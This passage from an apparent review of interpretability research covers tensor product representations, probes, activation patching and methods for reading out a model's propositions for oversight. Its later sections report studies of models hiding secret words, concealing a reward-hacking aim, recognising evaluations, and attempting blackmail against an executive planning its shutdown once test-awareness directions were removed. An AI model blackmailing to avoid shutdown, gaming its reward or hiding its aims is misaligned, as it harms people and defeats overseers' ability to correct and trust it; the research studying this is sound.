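This is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode everything as directions, but not to TPRs in the general sense. The vectors in the table are sums of fillers multiplied by roles, with the single numbers 1 and 0.1 as the roles. Exact linear unbinding is impossible because one role is a multiple of the other. A TPR could therefore fit such a network well even though none of the usual linear methods could read its contents.

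It is unclear whether language models do this. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and their networks with 512 or more units used separate directions for each position. Storing items by size suits a task that always recalls them in the same order, but to answer a question about Bob, a model would first have to remove every item stored at a larger size.

### Facts the text doesn't mention

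If the question were "Which country does Bob live in?", the model would also need to know that Oslo is in Norway. The prompt doesn't say so, and the model has to get this fact from its weights. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues showed that a simple operation can approximate this step for many relations:

$$v_{\text{object}}\approx W_R\,v_{\text{subject}}+b_R$$

For the relation "city in country", the relation-decoding operator uses a matrix W<sub>R</sub> and a vector b<sub>R</sub> to turn the vector for Oslo into one from which the model's last step produces "Norway".

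In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) asked whether the operators for different relations have anything in common. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with one system that combines a vector for the relation with a vector for the subject. It had fewer than a million parameters and was more accurate than the original operators.

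To find out why, they applied each operator to the subjects of other relations. The operators for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable. Other operators shared the property "country". The operators therefore seem to extract a general property of the subject instead of a specific relation. This is not enough for binding, because if someone was born in Norway and works in Italy, an operator that only extracts "country" cannot match each country to its relation.

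The shared system also generalised poorly to new relations, except for arithmetic ones such as "plus 6" and those very similar to relations in its training data. Christ and colleagues trained it to produce the correct answers, so, as with a probe, its success doesn't show that GPT-J itself recovers the facts this way.

### A transformer built to follow rules

Building a network by hand avoids uncertainty about what it does. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming language for symbolic rules, each with a condition and an action, and a compiler that turns programs in that language into the weights of a slightly modified transformer. One program takes a single example, in which "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", and applies the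 same pattern to a new sentence. It works just as well on strings of meaningless symbols, so it can't be relying on knowledge of English.

Each token in this transformer has a set of named variables. To answer the question about Bob, a rule could look for a token whose variable "person" is Bob and whose variable "kind" is city. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in an appendix to the journal version, show that TPRs can encode these variables. The variables are the roles and their values are the fillers. If the roles are orthogonal and all vectors have length one, the match between a query and a key that specify m variables is

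$$q\cdot k=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\cdot f_i'$$

If different names also have orthogonal vectors, then "Rome" has the right kind but the wrong person, so its match is ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. "Oslo" has the right kind and the right person, so its match is 1. Attention can therefore search for a token by its combination of properties, and TPRs and lookups can be parts of one mechanism.

With the right program, a transformer of this type can compute anything a computer can. This refutes the claim that transformers can't follow symbolic rules, but it isn't evidence that training produces such a transformer. Smolensky and Fernandez's group explicitly leave that question open.

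### Which of these are filler-role binding?

An additive tag looks very different from a tensor product, but a linearly transformed TPR can reproduce it. If we add an extra entry of 1 to the filler and role vectors, the product (f, 1) ⊗ (r, 1) contains every entry of f and of r, and a matrix W can pick these out to give f + r. So if a vector contains just one item, a good TPR fit can't tell us whether the model adds or multiplies. It makes a difference when one vector contains both cities:

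$$(\text{Rome}+b_1)+(\text{Oslo}+b_2)=(\text{Rome}+b_2)+(\text{Oslo}+b_1)$$

Additive tags solve the binding problem only if the items stay in separate vectors, so they can't explain how the single vector at a full stop could encode the order of a whole sentence, as the TPR fits suggest it does.

The two accounts also predict different changes when a city moves from the first pair to the second. With additive tags, the change is b₂ − b₁ for every city, whereas with a tensor product it is city ⊗ (r₂ − r₁), which depends on the city. One could test this by estimating the change from Rome and applying it to Oslo. Feng and Steinhardt's edits used an average over many countries, and the edits' success favours addition, though an average could also work with a tensor product if the country vectors have a lot in common.

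Positional and lexical retrieval fit the filler-role description easily. The role of "Oslo" is "second clause" in positional retrieval and "Bob" in lexical retrieval. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a combined version, in which models index each attribute by both an entity and a relation, like a cell in a table. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds that models encode the traits of the current entity and the previous one in largely orthogonal directions. Orthogonal roles would produce this pattern, but so would unrelated vectors. To distinguish these, researchers could fit one transformation from current-entity traits to previous-entity traits and test it on traits left out of the fitting, as in the tests with missing pairs.

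The reflexive pointer is harder to redescribe because it identifies the answer's token without specifying the answer's role. It is better understood as the result of an earlier retrieval. Lookbacks are a procedure, and a TPR can describe the vectors they use but not how they move information between tokens. Lookbacks are also closer to the classical picture that Fodor and McLaughlin defended, because "Oslo" has a vector at its own position and doesn't exist only as part of a sum.

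A model could use both separate tokens and a packed vector, so the most useful experiment would give the two conflicting information. It would replace the full-stop vectors in the original prompt with those from "Ann lives in Oslo, Bob lives in Rome.", leaving all other vectors unchanged. If the model then answers "Rome", it relies on the full stop, and if it answers "Oslo", it relies on the words. "Oslo" seems more likely for simple questions, because Prakash and colleagues could trace the answer directly from its own token to the end of the question. A task that depends on the whole sentence, such as judging whether it is true, might give the opposite result.

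## What do interpretability methods show when they find structure?

Much of the evidence about language models so far comes from a few general tools, such as probes and edits to activations. Zhang and McCoy derive four such tools from tensor product representations, and this derivation would explain why all four work. But most of them would also work if a network had an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair, so their success is mainly evidence that activations are sums of vectors. Critics also worry that an analyst's tools can create the structure the analyst seems to find. The best protection is a hypothesis that could easily fail, tested on combinations it was not fitted to.

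### The linear representation hypothesis

Zhang and McCoy write the linear representation hypothesis as

$$h=\sum_i c_i$$

where h is an activation and each cᵢ is the vector of one concept. If the concepts are words, this leaves out their arrangement. If they are filler-role pairs, it doesn't. "The chef will see the poet" then becomes

$$h=c_{\text{chef, subject}}+c_{\text{see, verb}}+c_{\text{poet, object}}$$

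which differs from the vector for "The poet will see the chef". This version leaves out something else, which is how chef-as-subject is related to chef-as-object. The TPR hypothesis specifies this:

$$c_{f,r}=W(f\otimes r)$$

The difference between two nouns then has the same source in every role:

$$c_{\text{nurse},r}-c_{\text{chef},r}=W\big((\text{nurse}-\text{chef})\otimes r\big)$$

The TPR hypothesis is therefore a stricter form of the linear representation hypothesis. To support it, an experiment has to rule out both a bag of words and a sum of unrelated pair vectors.

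### Four tools from one fit

Zhang and McCoy used 29,645 sentences of the form "The chef will see the poet", made from 77 occupations and five verbs. They studied three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and three language models, where they took the last layer's vector at the full stop. For each model, they fitted one TPR with the roles subject, verb and object. On new sentences, the fits explained 90% to 94% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors (an R² of 0.90 to 0.94) and 64% to 74% for the language models.

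The first tool is the vector analogy, as in king − man + woman ≈ queen. Take these four sentences:

- A: The chef will see the poet.
- B: The chef will help the pilot.
- C: The nurse will help the pilot.
- D: The nurse will see the poet.

If the activations are TPRs, then

$$h_B=W(\text{chef}\otimes s+\text{help}\otimes v+\text{pilot}\otimes o)+b$$

$$h_C=W(\text{nurse}\otimes s+\text{help}\otimes v+\text{pilot}\otimes o)+b$$

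where s, v and o are the three roles. Everything except the subject cancels when we subtract:

$$h_C-h_B=W\big((\text{nurse}-\text{chef})\otimes s\big)$$

Adding this to the vector for A replaces its chef with a nurse:

$$h_A-h_B+h_C=W(\text{nurse}\otimes s+\text{see}\otimes v+\text{poet}\otimes o)+b=h_D$$

Zhang and McCoy tested this by checking whether D was the closest of all possible sentences to the computed vector. They kept A, B and C among the candidates, which makes the test harder than many earlier word-analogy tests. When they replaced h<sub>C</sub> − h<sub>B</sub> with the difference that the fitted TPR predicts, accuracy was at least as high. In one embedding model, ModernBERT, the cosine between the predicted and actual differences was 0.94.

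The derivation doesn't depend on the tensor product, because the same terms cancel if we replace every W(f ⊗ r) with an arbitrary vector for that pair. Successful analogies are therefore evidence that each pair makes a fixed contribution to the sum, whether or not the network binds fillers to roles. Additive analogies may also extend beyond activations to weights. *Additive Analogies Reveal Compositional Structure in Neural Network Weights* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2025) treats all the weights of a network as one vector and reports that adding and subtracting such vectors can produce networks with new functions, though its abstract gives no success rates.

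The second tool is the linear probe. A fitted TPR already contains the parts of one. We can undo W and b to get an estimate T̂ of the grid of filler-role products, unbind the role we are interested in, and compare the result with each filler vector:

$$\text{score}(f,r_i)=f^{\top}\,\hat{T}\,u_i$$

Here uᵢ is the dual vector of role i. Every step is linear, so the procedure is a linear probe. For the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the constructed probes and the ordinary trained ones both identified subjects, verbs and objects at least 99.8% of the time. For ModernBERT the constructed probes were worse, identifying subjects 90% of the time compared with 99% for the trained probes.

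The constructed probes also did badly where trained probes did. Zhang and McCoy repeated the experiment on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-digit sequences. In one network that reverses sequences, a trained probe identified the first digit only 59% of the time, and the constructed probe 57%. The network never made a mistake, and its decoder got 99.96% of the sequences right when it received the fitted TPR instead of the network's own encoding. A linear probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that information is missing, because the decoder can use non-linear operations to recover information that a linear probe cannot.

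The third tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, called features, only a few of which should be active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one concept. Zhang and McCoy constructed autoencoders with one feature for each of the 159 filler-role pairs. They measured how often a feature was more active in a sentence that contained its pair than in one that did not. The average was 95% for Qwen3-8B and above 99% for the other five models. The constructed autoencoders did as well as or better than most of the trained ones on this measure.

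The constructed autoencoders also reproduced the activations well, with an average R² of 0.96. For the language model OLMo-2-13B, R² was 0.98, although the TPR used to construct the autoencoder explained only 64% of the variation. The autoencoder can score higher because it receives the activation itself and can adjust the strength of 159 features to reproduce it, whereas the TPR has to predict the activation from the three words alone. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the filler-role pairs account for the activation.

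None of these comparisons can show that the models bind fillers to roles, because the fitted TPRs were large enough to store an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair. Zhang and McCoy's sentences have 82 fillers and three roles, while their filler vectors have 128 or 256 numbers and their role vectors have four. McCoy and colleagues addressed this problem with a penalty.

Another experiment in their paper does bear on binding. They refitted the TPRs without seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, then tested them on sentences that contained at least one of these noun-role pairs. For the embedding models, average R² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. This is good evidence that these models reuse noun vectors across roles, because fits that contained no information about the missing pairs should have lost most of the variation due to one of the sentence's three words. Zhang and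 McCoy did not report this test for the language models, so the evidence of binding in those models still comes from the similar tests by McCoy and colleagues.

### Which activation does the patch start from?

The fourth tool, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. In Zhang and McCoy's experiment, the source prompt has a sentence such as "The linguist will see the student", followed by a passive version that stops just before the last noun, which should be "linguist". The destination prompt has "actor" in place of "linguist", so the correct completion is "actor".

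Standard patching copies the activation at one layer and position from the source run into the destination run. If the answer changes from "actor" to "linguist", that activation carried information about the subject.

Zhang and McCoy then constructed an activation with a fitted TPR instead:

$$\hat h_{\text{dest}}=h_{\text{source}}-W\big((\text{linguist}-\text{actor})\otimes s\big)$$

They compared the effects of the two kinds of patch across all layers and positions. The correlation was above 0.999 for all three language models, which they take as evidence that TPR structure explains why patching works.

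The interpretation of this correlation depends on where the constructed activation is inserted, which the paper leaves unclear. The formula starts from the real source activation, which is what standard patching inserts. If the constructed activation is also inserted into the destination run, a TPR that predicted no difference between linguists and actors would leave the source activation unchanged, so the patch would be identical to standard patching and the correlation would be 1. A perfect TPR would instead turn the source activation into the destination activation, and the patch would have no effect.

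| Run that receives the constructed activation | If the predicted difference is zero | If the predicted difference is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Same result as standard patching | No effect |
| Source | No effect | Same result as inserting the real destination activation |

If the constructed activation goes into the source run, and Zhang and McCoy compared it with a standard patch in the same direction, the result would be impressive but also surprising, because TPRs with the same roles left more than a quarter of the variation at the full stop unexplained. The obvious check is to set the predicted difference to zero and recalculate the correlation, but the paper doesn't report this. For now, the correlation adds little to the case for TPRs. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS are much better evidence, because an edit of zero would have left the model's answer unchanged and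 counted as a failure.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

The other group of objections is about whether the structure is in the model or was introduced by the analyst. One of the earliest is that if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, including tasks the model itself has not learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is the difference between its accuracy on a real task and on a control task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn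 them by memorising which label goes with which word.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one could memorise random labels almost as well, so we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the control than on the real task. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 and 26.0 points). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes it easier to tell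 which word is present.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control task always comes from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74% on random labels, yet the paper's other tests suggested that this method was less able than ordinary probes to learn the task by itself. Selectivity is therefore an imperfect measure of how much the probe itself learns.

A control is also useful only if it lets the control probe use the same shortcut the real probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would make a patch succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale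 where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, the real probes scored 0.28 higher than the controls on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found an even clearer difference in small networks on artificial tasks. Its control probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) stayed at 50%, while the real ones reached almost 100%.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that an activation encodes a property. This is reasonable if the control matches the likely shortcut, but a selective probe can still find information that the model never uses.

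DISCOVER avoids the original form of this objection. A probe can compute the answer from the activation it is given, but a fitted TPR predicts the activation from the words and their roles, so it can't extract anything from the activation. A similar problem remains for binding, where the equivalent of a control task is the encoder with a random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted that encoder well too, so an ordinary fit has very low selectivity for binding, though leaving pairs out of the fit raises the selectivity.

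### Edits that work by an unusual route

A successful causal intervention shows that an activation can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that the effect may occur through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose a researcher is studying an activation (x, y) in a network that answers "cats" if z + 2y is positive and "dogs" if it is negative. The number z comes from elsewhere in the network and is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The number x is also 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Changing y can change the answer, but y is 0 for every normal input, so the activation plays no part in choosing the answer for those inputs.

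Now the researcher tests the hypothesis that the direction (1, 1) encodes the animal. The edit takes the activation for cats, (1, 0), removes its component along that direction and inserts the component from the activation for dogs, (−1, 0):

$$(1,0)-(0.5,\,0.5)+(-0.5,\,-0.5)=(0,-1)$$

The output changes from 1 to 1 + 2(−1) = −1, so the network's answer becomes "dogs", as the hypothesis predicted. But the edit worked by making y negative, which never happens in normal use. Replacing the whole activation with (−1, 0) would have had no effect.

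This is most likely to happen when a researcher searches for the direction whose edits change behaviour most successfully, since that search favours any direction that includes y. In constituent surgery, McCoy and colleagues instead fit a TPR to normal activations and only then use it to make edits. They contrast this with distributed alignment search, which trains its directions to make interventions work. In the example, the fitted TPR would represent replacing cats with dogs as a change of (−2, 0) in the activation. The edited activation would be (−1, 0), and the answer would correctly stay the same.

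The high success rates in GPT-OSS are therefore hard to dismiss as an illusion of this kind. An illusion is still possible, because a small error in the fit could affect something like y, and later layers could amplify it. The edits to GPT-OSS also changed many tokens in every layer at once, so they show that the model's answers depend on the edited constituents, but not which route the information normally takes.

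### Other explanations of the same vectors

Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. The earlier code for two-letter strings shows how this can happen:

| String | Vector |
|---|---|
| AA | (−3, 4.5) |
| AB | (−4, 7.5) |
| BA | (−1, 5.5) |
| BB | (−2, 8.5) |

The vector might encode the first letter and the second letter, or it might encode the first letter and whether the second letter matches it. Both descriptions identify every string, and a flexible enough probe could read out either of them.

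They make different predictions if we require each part to make a fixed contribution to a sum. On the first explanation, AA and BB together contain the same parts as AB and BA, so the two pairs should have the same total. They do:

$$(-3,4.5)+(-2,8.5)=(-4,7.5)+(-1,5.5)=(-5,13)$$

Under the second explanation, AA is "A, same" and BA is "B, different", while AB is "A, different" and BB is "B, same". The total for AA and BA should therefore equal the total for AB and BB. But the totals are (−4, 10) and (−6, 16), so this explanation fails.

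Sutter and colleagues made a more general argument in 2025 about alignment maps, which translate between a network's activations and the variables of a hypothetical algorithm. If the map can be any function, it can make almost any algorithm appear to fit. In the example, an unrestricted map could be a lookup table that maps the vector for AA to "A, same". To change "same" to "different", the researcher would look up the vector for "A, different" and insert it. A network that copies strings would then output AB, as the hypothesis predicts. The intervention succeeds because the table contains the right vectors, not because the network represents sameness separately from the first letter.

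There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the four combinations of two yes-or-no properties to these four strings, and a lookup table works for all of them. If the properties have to contribute to a sum, only eight work. Those eight all describe the same two properties, the first letter and the second letter, with different labels.

McCoy and colleagues do not discuss these critics by name, but they give reasons why a TPR could easily fail to fit. Once the roles are chosen, a TPR is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the filler vectors when the role vectors are held fixed, and vice versa. Most functions that a neural network can compute don't have this form. Many of their fits did fail. For example, left-to-right roles were a poor fit for networks that reverse lists, even though they are a sensible way to describe a list.

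However, the strength of this restriction depends on the role scheme. With neighbour roles, the first A in AA has the role "between the start and A", while the A in AB has the role "between the start and B". No two of the four strings share a filler-role pair, so a TPR with these roles could fit any four vectors, just as a lookup table could.

The risk that a TPR fit acts as a lookup table matters much less for longer lists, where many strings share the same filler-role pairs. This risk is why the comparison between 729 neighbour roles and 21 two-sided ones is useful, since the larger scheme had more freedom and still did worse. Withholding some pairs from the fit is another safeguard, because a lookup table has no entry for them, whereas a TPR has to predict their vectors from the filler and role vectors it has already learned.

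### What a good fit leaves open

As with the small networks, a TPR with a detailed role scheme can fit a network that uses a simpler one, by giving the same vector to roles that the network treats alike, such as "first and last" and "first and fourth from the end". High approximation accuracy therefore shows that the role scheme makes every distinction that matters to the decoder, but the network may ignore some of the scheme's distinctions.

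For GPT-OSS, the best-fitting scheme for turning sentences into the passive had 1,130 roles, but the model may well use far fewer distinctions. McCoy and colleagues suggest removing parts of a successful fit until any further removal reduces accuracy. They did not do this, because they wanted to know whether any TPR fits, not which one the model uses. However, the edits that moved adjectives between grammatical positions show that the model responds to at least those distinctions.

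It is also uncertain which binding operation the network uses. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major vector symbolic architectures, including Plate's, are special cases of linearly transformed TPRs, so DISCOVER would fit a network that used any of them.

How fillers get their roles may be the hardest remaining problem. To give a letter the role "second letter of list x", someone has to write a program that can parse computer code. The equation that then turns fillers and roles into a vector is simple, but the program doesn't have to be. If such a scheme predicts withheld pairs and supports precise edits, the model's activations must reflect something close to the scheme's categories. But a fitted TPR doesn't show how the model assigns words and letters to those categories.

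## Can a model's propositions be read out for oversight?

A model's propositions can be read out only in simple cases so far. Researchers can decode facts such as who lives where from a language model's activations, and the decoded facts can stay correct when the model's answers are wrong. But this method needs a fixed list of names, countries, occupations and foods. Methods with an open vocabulary have worked on commercial models, but they give either single words with no structure or plain-language answers that are often wrong. None of these methods reliably separates what a model represents from what it takes to be true or is trying to achieve.

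### A log of thoughts

Someone who oversees a language model needs a record of what the model takes to be true and what its goals are. This record should not depend on what the model says, because the model might be wrong about itself or mislead the overseer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not be accurate. Chalmers cites experiments in which models gave false reasons for their answers.

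Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take an AI system's computational state as input and list the system's propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log can't be complete, because a system that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. He therefore suggests recording only active attitudes or the most significant ones, or searching for those that meet some criterion.

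Reading out a model's propositions resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all those facts about a human being, but researchers can record every weight and activation of a neural network. They still lack a theory for inferring beliefs and other attitudes from this data. Most theories philosophers have proposed rely on information, use or both. A state represents cats by information if cats normally cause it, and by use if it makes the system act in ways directed at cats. Probes mainly provide evidence about information, while causal interventions mainly provide evidence about use.

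An overseer would not first have to settle whether AI systems have minds. Chalmers points out that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal in some sense, and he thinks such "generalized" attitudes could help predict and explain what a system does.

### What existing tools leave out

Chalmers considers four kinds of tool and finds none of them close to a thought log. One is causal tracing, which looks for where a model stores a fact. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model continues with "Paris". Researchers corrupt the activations for the tower until the model no longer does this, then restore individual activations to see which ones bring "Paris" back. Certain middle layers matter most, and when researchers edit one of them so that the model outputs "Rome", its travel advice changes too. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel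 Tower", so the edit seems to affect something narrower than a belief. Causal tracing also tests one chosen fact at a time, so it can't reveal a fact that nobody thought to look for.

Probes have the same problem if each proposition needs its own probe. They also need training examples for which someone knows whether the proposition is true. Such examples are easy to get for a board game but much harder to get for most of what people discuss with a language model. It also isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

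Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list of propositions. Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 100 features were active at a time, so an overseer could in principle log the active features for every token. But most interpretable features seem to correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda or sadness, and a list of concepts leaves out how they combine. Some features may not correspond to concepts the model is using. For example, a feature that is active whenever the model flatters someone could reflect a habit of flattery even if the model isn't thinking about flattery.

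Written reasoning avoids these problems because it consists of sentences and can mention goals and probabilities. But it can be false or leave out important steps, and it is less informative about systems that don't use it to reach their answers.

### From words to propositions

Chalmers thinks the work of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, partly addresses the problem of needing a separate probe for each proposition. Their method decodes the parts of a proposition and then works out which parts belong together. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2, and texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. With cities in place of countries, it would process "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo." as follows:

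1. A name probe examines the activation at every token and reports "Ann", "Bob" or nothing.
2. A city probe does the same and reports "Rome", "Oslo" or nothing.
3. For each city, the method calculates how strongly its activation is bound to each name's activation.
4. It pairs each city with the name that has the highest score and outputs LivesIn(Ann, Rome) and LivesIn(Bob, Oslo).

The first two steps use ordinary linear probes, with one direction for each item. The third step builds on binding IDs, the matching tags that models appear to add to the vectors of words that belong together. To compare tags, Feng and colleagues needed to know how tags on names match tags on cities. They learned this by erasing the tags and seeing what restores them.

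They first moved the tags of both names to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the cities. The model could then only guess who lives where, so it gave the correct city a probability of about ½. Next they added a small vector x to the first name and subtracted it from the second, and added y to the first city and subtracted it from the second. If x and y match, the first name is bound to the first city again and the probability of the correct answers rises. Near the midpoint, this probability should be roughly

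$$F(x,y)\approx\tfrac12+x^{\top}Hy$$

where the matrix H says which changes to names match which changes to cities. Changing only the names has no effect, because y is then zero. The entries of H are the second derivatives of F:

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}$$

Feng and colleagues kept the 50 most important dimensions of H, out of 5,120, and called them the binding subspace. When they swapped two people's activations within this subspace, the model also swapped their attributes in its answers.

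They trained the item probes on template sentences and tested the whole method on short stories and Spanish translations, each containing six propositions. The table shows how often all six were right, followed by the average overlap between the decoded propositions and the true ones. Overlap is the number of propositions in both sets divided by the number in either, so five right and one wrong gives 5/7, or 0.71. For comparison, they asked the model questions about each text.

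| Text | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100%, 1.00 | 97%, 0.99 |
| Stories | 93%, 0.98 | 55%, 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40%, 0.78 | 26%, 0.78 |
| Templates, with "Always answer the opposite." | 7%, 0.49 | 98%, 0.99 |
| Stories, with the same instruction | 4%, 0.48 | 55%, 0.90 |
| Spanish, with the same instruction | 6%, 0.51 | 24%, 0.76 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0%, 0.00 | 9%, 0.68 |

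Asking the model worked at least as well as probing it, except when something made the model answer wrongly. A misleading instruction hardly affected the probe, and training the model to give wrong answers in Spanish reduced its overlap only from 0.78 to 0.68. In a third test, the model tended to treat people in stereotypically male jobs as men, even when this contradicted the text. The probe was less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect how the model binds words as well as how it answers.

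The binding step is essential. When a random subspace replaced it, overlap on the templates fell to 0.33, about what we would expect if half of the attributes went to the wrong person. Many of the errors in Spanish come from the item probes rather than from binding, since the food probe found the right items in only 58% of texts.

These results show that the model had represented the facts correctly and that its wrong answers arose later. This is not very surprising, because a model that has to avoid the right answer needs some information about what that answer is. The method would be much less useful if a model gave misleading answers without first representing the truth. An overseer who has the text can read where Bob lives, so the method would be most useful where the model draws its own conclusions, which Feng and colleagues did not test.

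It is also unclear how well the method scales. With three people, the binding scores did not clearly separate the second from the third. When a text describes changes, the model may not hold a complete record at any one position. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that, for texts about objects in boxes, probes on Llama-3.1-70B did not find the contents of all the boxes in the activation at the final token. The probes may have missed this information, or the model may store each change where the text mentions it and combine the changes only when a question requires it.

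The Hyperdimensional Probe, also from 2025, decodes activations through a vector symbolic architecture, the family of encodings that includes Plate's. Unbinding and clean-up need known roles and fillers, so researchers have to choose the roles and vocabulary in advance, as with propositional probes. A good result can also reflect structure introduced by training the decoder, as with Dhanraj's arithmetic encoder.

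### Asking questions about activations

A different approach is to let a language model do the interpreting. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer plain-language questions about activations from the original model. The question comes after a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After the copy's second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, rescaled to the same length:

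$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activations.

This removes the need for a fixed vocabulary or list of roles, since one can ask who lives in Oslo. The oracle can also recover some information that the text doesn't contain. In one test, Gemma models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about invented people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. It answered about 14% of the questions correctly for three open-weight models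 and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open-weight models themselves could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people. Some of this gap may arise because a name alone doesn't necessarily activate everything the model has stored about that person.

The answers are hard to trust, though. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle often guesses wrongly and doesn't indicate when it is unsure. It could also answer correctly by reconstructing the text from the activations and reading it as anyone would, which would reveal little about the model. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) tried to prevent this by training on questions about what a model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but it still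 hallucinated frequently.

Bauer and colleagues found that their oracle was right 46.6% of the time on the secret-word test. When they asked it ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. An overseer could use this method to find leads, but the lack of an agreed answer would not show that a model has no secret.

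Training an oracle on a secretive model may not solve the problem either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for specific concepts in oracles trained on activations from models that hide a word.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) already uses oracles to ask whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers present the options in both orders and average the results, to allow for a preference for the last option. But using the word "believe" in the question doesn't guarantee that the answer is about belief. The standard recipe for training oracles includes no examples in which someone had established what a model believed, so an oracle might give the same answer for a model that was only considering the possibility.

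### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without training an interpreter. They ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activations at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

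$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and applies the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's readout. Averaging over many prompts picks out words that the model could say in a suitable context, even if it isn't about to say them.

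The readouts can reveal intermediate steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2, the readout contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. The model also uses these representations. After it silently chose soccer as a sport, replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made it report rugby. Only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's vector lay in the part that the lens reads, but swapping this part changed the model's reports far more often than swapping the rest.

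Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to safety tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional". The model never tried blackmail in 180 attempts, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake" and similar words, this figure fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. So its recognition of the test was one cause of its good behaviour, although it still didn't attempt blackmail in most cases after the removal.

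In another experiment, a model had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its training answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even for unrelated questions, but never in the readouts of a comparison model without the aim.

A readout is still a list of words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show how the model connects them. In the blackmail test, the readouts also included "murder", which could concern something the model might do, something that might happen to it, or neither. This is the binding problem again, which the lens can't solve because it scores each word separately. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and some readouts make no sense to a human reader.

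### Four things an overseer needs

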